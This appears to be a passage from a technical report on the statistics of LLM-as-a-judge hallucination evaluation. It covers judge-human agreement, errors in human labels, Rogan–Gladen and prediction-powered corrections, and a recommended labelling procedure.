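Lee and colleagues don't say how many pairs they used, so the precision of these figures is unknown. They used 20 cases of each type in a separate check of the judge's explanations. If they also used 20 pairs of each type here, 85% would mean 17 pairs, with a 95% confidence interval from about 64% to 95%. Even agreement on all 20 would be compatible with a true rate as low as 84%.

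The task also differed from ordinary pairwise judging because the two responses answered different prompts and the judge scored each one separately. If many pairs combined a very high score with a very low one, the order would have been easy to agree on.

An expert also rescored 50 responses and came within 10 points of the judge on 45 of them. High agreement was easy to reach, because the procedure kept the highest-scoring response from each run, and the judge had given 41 of the 50 at least 80 points. Someone who gave every response 90 would have come within 10 points of the judge on all 41.

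The rank correlation between the expert and the judge is more informative. It was 0.60 for extrinsic hallucination (unsupported additions) and 0.79 for intrinsic hallucination. In both checks, agreement was weaker for extrinsic hallucination, the type closest to a failure of reference faithfulness.

### Why agreement is sometimes 97% or higher

Some results are much higher than those from Helsinki. The judge in *HALP* matched the experts' consensus on 97% of 200 examples, and GLM chose the true answer in 99% of Ballı's repaired Turkish pairs. The Helsinki data help explain the gap, because they show that the same judges can score very differently on easier material.

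Valjakka and colleagues looked at how often the three best judges (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 and Claude) disagreed with the main annotator under the correctness prompt:

| Answers | Disagreement with the annotator |
|---|---|
| Up to 32 tokens | 4–5% |
| Complete, 96 tokens or more | 18–19% |
| Cut off by the length limit | 20–23% |

With only short answers, the test would have shown agreement of about 95%. Longer answers usually contain more claims, so the judge or the annotator has more chances to miss an error.

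Long answers were also harder for people, but less so. On complete answers, Claude's kappa with the main annotator was 0.81 and the second person's was 0.83. On answers cut off by the length limit, Claude's fell to 0.58 and the second person's only to 0.75.

Supplying a reference answer or a source passage makes the task easier too, which may partly explain the 99% on Ballı's pairs.

Small samples of simple cases can be especially misleading. Valjakka and colleagues tested seven judges on six simple examples, such as a correct answer with a false detail added. Every judge got all six right, including Llama-3-8B, which missed about three quarters of Mistral's hallucinations under the same prompt.

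How people produce the labels also matters. A consensus of three experts removes some individual mistakes, whereas the Helsinki comparison used one person's labels for all 900 answers. The 97% in *HALP* is raw agreement, which can be high simply because hallucinations are rare.

### The right ranking from the wrong labels

A judge can disagree with people about many individual answers and still rank systems as they do. The Helsinki results contain an extreme example. The table shows the share of each model's answers that the annotator or the judge marked as hallucinated:

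| Labels from | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 38.0% | 44.7% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness prompt | 79.3% | 81.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4, correctness prompt | 37.7% | 47.0% | 58.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, correctness prompt | 22.3% | 20.7% | 12.7% |

Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 ranked the three models in the same order as the annotator, even though its kappas were only between 0.02 and 0.31. All four commercial judges produced this order under both prompts. Three models can appear in only six orders, so this isn't strong evidence of skill, but GPT-5.4's low kappas show that a judge can rank models correctly without its labels agreeing closely with the annotator's.

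A judge's errors don't change the ranking of systems if they affect every system about equally, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out. With the longer correctness prompt, GPT-5-nano wrongly flagged 24 of Llama's truthful answers and missed 24 of its hallucinations. The judge's labels and the annotator's therefore gave the same hallucination rate, 44.7%, although 48 of the 300 labels differed.

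Judge errors that affect one system more than another can reverse the ranking. Llama-3-8B missed so many of Mistral's hallucinations that it ranked Mistral first, although the annotator had ranked it last.

The same averaging happens with pairs. Suppose systems A and B answer 3,000 questions. Only B hallucinates on 2,000 of them, and only A on the other 1,000. A judge picks the truthful answer 60% of the time, whichever system wrote it. On average, A wins 1,200 of the comparisons it should win and 400 of those it should lose. It beats B by 1,600 to 1,400, so the judge ranks the systems correctly even though it gets 1,200 comparisons wrong.

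Rank correlations across many systems can therefore be very high without showing that individual verdicts are reliable. Xu and colleagues, for example, found a correlation of 0.9955 between their weighted panel and human voters. This limitation may not matter to a developer who only wants to know which of two models is better, but someone who wants to remove hallucinated answers before users see them needs the individual verdicts to be right.

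### What annotated examples add

A tester can also show the judge what people decided about similar texts. Tamber and colleagues built a judge called FaithJudge this way. Several of them worked for Vectara, which has its own hallucination detector. The team tested FaithJudge on FaithBench, a set of 75 articles, each summarized by ten different models. The set is deliberately difficult because its makers chose articles whose summaries automatic detectors had disagreed about.

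To judge one summary, FaithJudge puts the other nine summaries of the same article in the prompt. The prompt also shows which passages human annotators marked as hallucinated, the relevant parts of the article and how serious each problem was. This table compares each model's balanced accuracy with those examples and its best result without them:

| Judge model | Without examples | With nine annotated summaries |
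|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 68.8% | 84.0% |

The examples helped every judge except the small Llama. A majority vote of Qwen 72B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o scored 80.7%, better than any of the three alone but worse than o3-mini.

It is unclear how much the judges learned about the annotators' general standards. Models summarising the same article may make the same mistake, so a judge could recognise an error that a person had marked in another summary. Recognising repeated errors would be useful on a leaderboard, where people annotate some summaries of each article once and the judge then checks summaries from new models. But it would help much less with articles that nobody has annotated.

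Tamber and colleagues also excluded the most ambiguous cases from the accuracy figures. These were summaries that FaithBench's annotators had labeled "benign" because they added information that was true but absent from the article. Such information fails under reference faithfulness but can pass under factual correctness. When they gave FaithJudge the 84 benign cases anyway, it called 34 hallucinated and 50 consistent, so annotated examples had not led it to treat true additions uniformly.

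### When the human label is wrong

All these comparisons treat the human label as correct, but some of the judges' apparent errors may be the annotators' mistakes. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, looked for such mistakes in two older sets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. They asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to find any information that the article didn't support, give a reason and quote the passage.

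Both models agreed with the existing label on 82.6% of the 235 summaries in QAGS-C and 84.8% of the 1,600 in SummEval. That left 41 disputes in QAGS-C and 242 in SummEval. Two adjudicators re-examined all 41 QAGS-C disputes and the first 100 from SummEval. Before discussing their decisions, they agreed on 87.8% of the QAGS-C cases and 83% of the SummEval cases.

The table shows how often the final decision went against the original label:

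| Who disagreed with the label | QAGS-C | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Both models, which found a hallucination | 9 of 10 | 34 of 34 |
| Both models, which found none | 6 of 11 | 21 of 29 |
| Gemini alone | 6 of 8 | 20 of 27 |
| GPT-5 Mini alone | 1 of 12 | 3 of 10 |
| All disputes re-examined | 22 of 41 | 78 of 100 |

When both models disagreed with the original label, the adjudicators sided with the models in 71% of cases on QAGS-C and 87% on SummEval. If all 22 reversals on QAGS-C were right, 9.4% of its original labels were wrong, and a perfect judge would have scored 90.6% against them. Correcting the labels raised Gemini's measured accuracy from 87.7% to 96.2% and GPT-5 Mini's from 86.0% to 90.2%.

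Some of the old labels may reflect a different standard rather than carelessness. Three experts rated each SummEval summary from 1 to 5 for consistency with the article. The version of the data that Atasoy and colleagues used counts a summary as hallucinated if any expert gave it less than 5, so one expert's minor doubt could produce a "hallucinated" label that the adjudicators later rejected.

The method also risked favouring the models. The adjudicators were two of the researchers, and they saw the models' reasons and quoted passages before deciding. It is easier to accept an error that somebody has pointed out than to find one, and a persuasive explanation can be wrong. The adjudicators also followed their own definitions of hallucination instead of a shared written standard.

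If the two adjudicators still disagreed after discussion, a majority vote decided the final label, counting their two votes, the original label and the two models' verdicts. The adjudicators' votes cancelled out, so whenever the two models agreed, their verdict won even if the original label differed.

Nobody rechecked the summaries on which both models and the original label agreed. Any mistakes they shared counted as correct answers, so the new accuracy figures could be too high. A fairer test would hide the source of each verdict, have independent adjudicators decide before seeing any explanation, and include a random sample of the undisputed cases.

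## Can a small set of human labels turn the score into a hallucination rate?

A few hundred human labels can show how often a judge is wrong, and a tester can then correct for those mistakes in thousands of unchecked verdicts. This is simplest when the judge assesses one answer at a time. Ranked pairs need an extra step, and they give a hallucination rate only if people have measured one system's rate. In both cases, any mistakes in the human labels carry over into the result.

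### Correcting the share of flagged answers

Suppose a judge reads 1,000 answers from one system, one at a time, and flags 200 as hallucinated. The flagged rate is 20%, but the judge has flagged some truthful answers and missed some hallucinated ones. *Sensitivity* (Se) is the share of hallucinated answers that the judge flags, and *specificity* (Sp) is the share of truthful answers that it doesn't flag. This sensitivity is unrelated to the γ used earlier for pairwise judges.

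Let h be the hallucination rate and f the flagged rate. The judge flags a share Se of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flags a share 1 − Sp of the truthful ones, so

f = Se × h + (1 − Sp) × (1 − h)

Solving for h gives

h = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.92, a flagged rate of 20% becomes a hallucination rate of 0.12 / 0.77 = 15.6%. At that rate, 156 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, and the judge catches about 132 of them. It also wrongly flags about 68 of the 844 truthful answers, for a total of 200, which matches the 20% flagged rate.

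The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags truthful and hallucinated answers equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error. In the Helsinki study, GPT-5.4 under the faithfulness prompt flagged 99% of Mistral's answers, whether or not they were truthful, so J was 0.02. The correction turns 99% into the right hallucination rate, 51%, but only because sensitivity and specificity were measured on the same answers. If the judge flagged 98% of a new set, the formula would give a hallucination rate of 2%.

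The formula can also give a negative rate, which is impossible. If the first judge flagged only 5% of another system's answers, fewer than the 8% false alarms expected when every answer is truthful, the result would be −4%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of the four corrected figures for recommendations from the MovieLens catalogue were negative, and one of the judge's two error rates was estimated from only three labelled items. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative results with zero. Zero is a possible rate, but a negative result is also a sign that the measured specificity may be wrong for these answers.

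A judge that misses most errors can leave the true rate very uncertain. *Catching One in Five* (2026) considers a judge with a sensitivity of about 0.2, used to check AI agents that carry out transactions. If it flagged 10% of cases, the true rate could be from 29% to 56%, depending on the judge's exact error rates. On one set the judge flagged nothing, so no formula can recover the true rate.

### Labels from the wrong answers

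The tester already knows which answers in constructed pairs are false, so these pairs need no human labeling. But many constructed errors are unusually easy for judges to detect, so the pairs can overstate a judge's accuracy. If sensitivity and specificity both measure 0.97 on them, the same flagged rate of 20% gives 0.17 / 0.94 = 18.1%, when the right figure is 15.6%.

The mistake can be larger and go the other way. If the judge caught only half of the system's natural errors, with specificity still at 0.92, the true rate would be 28.6%, far above 18.1%.

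Pair accuracy can't replace sensitivity and specificity either, because it is one number and the correction needs two. Those two also depend on where the judge draws the line between truthful and hallucinated. The judge in the earlier example gave the truthful answers 9 and 6 and the false ones 7 and 4, so it ranked both pairs correctly. With a cut-off of 5, its sensitivity is 0.5 and its specificity is 1, and the correction turns a flagged rate of 20% into 40%. With a cut-off of 8, the two values swap, and the correction turns the same 20% into an impossible −60%.

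### How precise is the corrected rate?

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the judged answers and the human labels. Restated for hallucinations instead of correct answers, the variance behind it is approximately

[f(1 − f)/n + h² × Se(1 − Se)/m_H + (1 − h)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m_T] / J²

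where n is the number of judged answers, and m_H and m_T are the numbers of hallucinated and truthful answers that people have labelled. The square root times 1.96 is the 95% margin of error. With 1,000 judged answers and 100 labelled answers of each kind, our 15.6% has a margin of 6.8 percentage points. Lee and colleagues also make small-sample adjustments, such as adding one success and one failure to each set of labels, which give an interval from about 7% to 22%.

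Nearly three quarters of that variance comes from the specificity, because most of the answers are truthful. It would therefore help to label more truthful answers and fewer hallucinated ones. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a pilot set of, say, ten answers of each kind, estimating the judge's error rates from it, and dividing the remaining labels so that

m_H ≈ m_T × f/(1 − f) × √((1 − Se)/(1 − Sp))

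For 200 labels in our example, this means 51 hallucinated and 149 truthful answers, and the margin falls to 6.1 points. But nobody knows which answers are hallucinated before labelling them. A random sample of 200 would contain about 31 hallucinated and 169 truthful answers and have the same margin, so the rule offers no improvement over random sampling here. It is more useful when the tester can choose from a large collection of answers that are already labelled.

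If human labelers look for hallucinations only among the answers the judge flagged, the judge's sensitivity will appear to be 100% whatever its true value, because every hallucination they find is one the judge caught.

Lee and colleagues tested the intervals by simulating a judge that caught 70% of wrong answers and accepted 90% of right ones. They tried 21 true rates from 0% to 100%, with 1,000 judged and 200 labelled answers, and repeated each case 10,000 times. Intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few rates where the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The simulated judge had the same error rates on both sets of answers, so the test confirms the mathematics but can't show whether real judges' error rates also match across the two sets.

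### Subtracting the judge's average error

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses the labels more directly. It subtracts the judge's mean error on the labelled answers from its average on the unlabelled ones. Suppose the judge flags 20% of 1,000 unlabelled answers as hallucinated. On another 200, chosen at random from the same system, it flags 41 (20.5%) and people mark 32 (16%). The judge's mean error is 4.5 percentage points, so the estimated hallucination rate is 20% − 4.5% = 15.5%.

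A refinement called PPI++ chooses how far to trust the judge:

estimate = human rate on labelled answers + λ × (flagged rate on unlabelled answers − flagged rate on labelled answers)

With λ = 1 the estimator is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The tester picks the λ that minimizes the estimator's variance. For a poor judge, that λ is close to 0.

These are the 95% margins for our example, with 200 random labels and 1,000 further answers that only the judge has read:

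| Method | Margin around 15.6% |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±6.1 points |
| PPI | ±4.8 points |
| PPI++ with the best λ | ±3.9 points |

Rogan–Gladen does worse than throwing the judge away. PPI++ does better, and its margin is what people would achieve alone with about 337 labels.

This ordering holds generally. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any standard method can be for yes-or-no labels. They also ran simulations with 2,000 answers, of which people had labelled 1%, 5% or 10%. They varied the judge's sensitivity and specificity from 0.6 to 0.8 and ran each setting 1,000 times. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen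 intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

Rogan–Gladen's one advantage over PPI is that it doesn't need the labelled answers to have the same hallucination rate as the rest. It needs only the judge's two error rates to stay the same. Suppose the tester reuses an old labelled set in which half of the answers are hallucinated. Our judge would flag 46.5% of it, 3.5 points too few. PPI would add those 3.5 points to the new flagged rate of 20% and give 23.5%, while Rogan–Gladen would give the true rate, 15.6%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated labelled sets whose true rate differed from the test set's.

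The judge's error rates may change with the length or style of the answers, and if they do, the Rogan–Gladen correction also fails. The Helsinki judges disagreed with the annotator several times as often on long answers as on short ones, so labels for short answers would be a poor guide to the error rates for a chatbot that writes long ones.

### One set of labels for two systems

Reusing one system's labels for another halves the human work of comparing them, but the judge may miss more of one system's errors. Suppose A and B both hallucinate on 20% of questions and the judge's specificity is 0.92 for both, but its sensitivity is 0.85 for A and 0.65 for B, perhaps because B's errors are more polished. The judge flags 23.4% of A's answers and 19.4% of B's. If the tester corrects both figures using the judge's error rates on A, the estimates are 20% for A and 14.8% for B. The correction enlarges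 the false difference from 4 points to 5.2 because it divides by J, which is 0.77 here.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how bad this can get. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, and the judge, Mistral Large, read their reasoning without the final answer letter and decided whether it led to the right choice. The answer key supplied the true labels, so the criterion was a correct final answer, not the absence of hallucination. Fiedler used a third of the questions to measure the judge's errors and the rest to compare the models. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points:

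| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, labels for Qwen only | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, labels for each model | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, labels for each model | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, the shared correction gave a 95% interval of −49.3 to −19.4, which excluded zero but favored the wrong model. Mistral Large had accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections gave an interval of −63.5 to +52.8, too wide to show which model was better. PPI++ picked the right model with no more labels in total than the shared correction, but its interval of +5.9 to +23.7 missed the true difference.

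The judge's J for Gemma's biology answers was only 0.09, which a tester would have noticed before making the comparison. The problem was harder to notice in mathematics, where the difference in J between the two models was small enough to be chance, but the shared correction still led to the wrong conclusion that Qwen was better.

Separate corrections can also be too noisy to settle a comparison. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected two experimental conditions separately and got an interval of −14.6 to +19.7 points for their difference. More labels would narrow such an interval, but they wouldn't show that error rates measured on one set of answers apply to another.

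Correcting a judge with a small set of human labels may make its ranking less accurate. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots by win rate on Chatbot Arena, using human votes on 10% of the comparisons to correct the judge, and repeated this with 100 random splits. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the uncorrected ranking never matched the human ranking exactly, while the corrected one matched it in 37% of splits. With GPT-4.1, correction reduced exact matches from 86% of splits to 46%. When human votes covered 40% of the comparisons, correction helped GPT-4.1 too, increasing exact matches from 61% to 75%.

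### From a win rate to a difference in rates

The win-rate formula derived earlier can also run backwards. If the judge has no preference for either system when both answers are truthful or both are hallucinated, then

b − a = (w − 0.5) / (r − 0.5)

where a and b are the hallucination rates of A and B, w is A's win rate, and r is the judge's pair accuracy. A win rate of 54% and a pair accuracy of 80% give 0.04 / 0.30, so A hallucinates on about 13 percentage points fewer questions than B.

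This figure is sensitive to errors in both the win rate and the pair accuracy, r. With 1,000 comparisons, the win rate has a margin of about 3 points, which becomes 10 points after dividing by 0.30. The tester can easily reduce this margin by having the judge compare more answers. Pair accuracy is harder to estimate precisely, because it has to come from natural pairs in which people found exactly one hallucination. If 100 such pairs put r between 0.72 and 0.88, the estimated difference ranges from about 11 to 18 points even when the win rate is exact.

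The assumption about preference matters more because a judge that likes A's style can raise A's win rate well above 50% even when both models hallucinate at the same rate.

A tester can avoid both assumptions by applying PPI to the pairs. Each pair gets a true score of +1 if only B hallucinates, −1 if only A does, and 0 otherwise, so the average true score is b − a. The judge's score is +1 when it picks A and −1 when it picks B, so if A wins 54% of all pairs, the judge's average score is 0.08. Suppose people label both answers in 300 random pairs and find that only B hallucinates in 54 and only A in 21. The average true score for those pairs is 0.11. If the judge's average on the same pairs is 0.07, its mean error is −0.04. Subtracting that error from the judge's average over all pairs gives 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.12, so B's hallucination rate is an estimated 12 percentage points higher than A's.

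To turn the difference between two systems into an absolute rate, the tester needs an *anchor*, a system whose hallucination rate people have measured on the same questions. If B is the anchor and its rate is 25%, a difference of 13 points puts A's rate at about 12%. With 300 labels, B's rate is uncertain by about 5 points either way, and that uncertainty carries over to A's rate. An anchor can also expose a faulty comparison. If people had measured B's rate at 10%, the same difference would put A's rate at −3%, which is impossible, and the most likely cause would be the judge's preference for A's style.

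The same anchor can be used for many new systems if the judge compares each one with it. But the judge's pair accuracy and preferences may differ between systems, so each system still needs some labelled pairs. Those labels alone give a rough hallucination rate for the system, and the judge's choices mainly make that estimate more precise.

### Intervals for a whole ranking

Kargi and Salinas place an interval around a new chatbot's Elo rating without collecting any human votes for it. They learn how far the judge's ratings usually miss from chatbots that people have already rated, using a method called *split conformal prediction*:

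1. For each of these chatbots, they take the gap between the judge-based and the human rating and divide it by the estimated random error of the judge-based rating.
2. They sort the results and, for a 90% interval, find a value that about 90% of them don't exceed. With 27 chatbots, a correction for the small number makes this the 26th smallest.
3. They multiply that value by the new chatbot's own random error, and go that far above and below its judge-based rating.

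If the value is 3 and the new chatbot's random error is 12 Elo points, the interval extends 36 points either way. An ordinary interval would cover only the random error, not any consistent disagreement between the judge and people.

Kargi and Salinas tried this with 55 chatbots and eight judges, using 27 chatbots to set the intervals and 28 to test them. When they fitted the ratings to wins and losses, the median interval was 132 to 261 points wide, depending on the judge. When they used win probabilities based on the judge's scores instead, it was 74 to 143 points wide, and the intervals contained the human rating 92–96% of the time.

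The guarantee holds only if the new chatbot's gap could have come from the same pool as the old chatbots' gaps. A new writing style that judges rate highly but people dislike would break it. The target is also human preference, and factuality was only one of the six criteria the judge scored. Even if the ratings reflected only truthfulness, a gap of 74 Elo points would correspond to a difference of about 21 percentage points in hallucination rate under a perfect judge.

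The same method could produce intervals for hallucination rates if people had measured those rates for a few dozen systems. At 200 labels per system, 27 systems would need 5,400 labels, which might be practical for the operator of a public leaderboard but for hardly anyone testing a single chatbot.

### When is it better just to label answers?

The value of a judge depends on how closely its labels follow the human ones, measured by their squared correlation:

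squared correlation = J² × h(1 − h) / (f(1 − f))

The squared correlation for our judge is 0.49. With unlimited judged answers, PPI++ can make an estimate from m human labels as precise as one from at most m / (1 − squared correlation) labels alone, so 200 labels are equivalent to at most about 390. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. By the same formula, judges at those thresholds reduce the number of labels needed by at most 40% and 20%.

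A judge adds less to human labels when the system it examines hallucinates less often, so the same judge can cross these thresholds from one system to another. If our judge examined a system that hallucinates on only 2% of questions, the squared correlation would fall to 0.13, because most of the flags would be false alarms.

Rogan–Gladen needs a more accurate judge. Lee and colleagues calculate that if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.854 for the method to give a better estimate than the same number of human labels used alone, even with unlimited judged answers. When both are 0.90, the method is better only for rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the requirement, though GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons.

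Chen and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena votes, estimating Claude Opus 4's win rate against three rivals with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They had 414 to 494 votes per rival and treated 10% as labelled. The 90% intervals were 27–30 points wide with PPI++, 35–44 with PPI and 76–96 with Rogan–Gladen. Yet the ordinary formula, applied to the 41 to 49 labelled votes without a judge, gives an interval at most about 26 points wide. The judges' sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.14–1.46, so they added little information. Both studies concern preference, on which people often disagree, and a judge may do better on plain factual questions.

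### A procedure

For someone who wants one system's hallucination rate, the evidence supports these steps:

1. Choose the questions and the criterion, such as factual correctness, and collect the system's own answers. Constructed answers are useful for screening judges but not for this step.
2. Draw at least 200 answers at random and have people label them without seeing the judge's verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* concedes that its labelling form displayed the verdict, which may have drawn the labels towards it. A second person should label some of the same answers. Arawjo's software accepts as few as 15 labels, but at a rate of 15.6% those would include only two or three hallucinations.
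3. Settle the judge's prompt on other answers, then run it on the whole collection, including the labelled part. A prompt tuned on the same labels will make the judge look better than it is.
4. Calculate sensitivity, specificity, J and the squared correlation. If the squared correlation is below 0.2, report the human rate and spend any remaining money on more labels.
5. Otherwise use PPI++. Keep Rogan–Gladen for labels from a set with a different hallucination rate, and only after checking on some of the new answers that the judge's error rates are similar.
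6. To compare systems, label a random sample from each one. If the judge ranks pairs, label both answers in a random sample of pairs, so that the same labels give the difference and an anchor.

The published result should include the raw and corrected rates, the method, the number of labels of each kind, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity with their intervals. Fiedler also wants every report to state which sources of randomness its intervals cover, and any comparison of systems to include the difference in J between them. If J is low or differs clearly between systems, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than searching for the method that gives the most favourable estimate.
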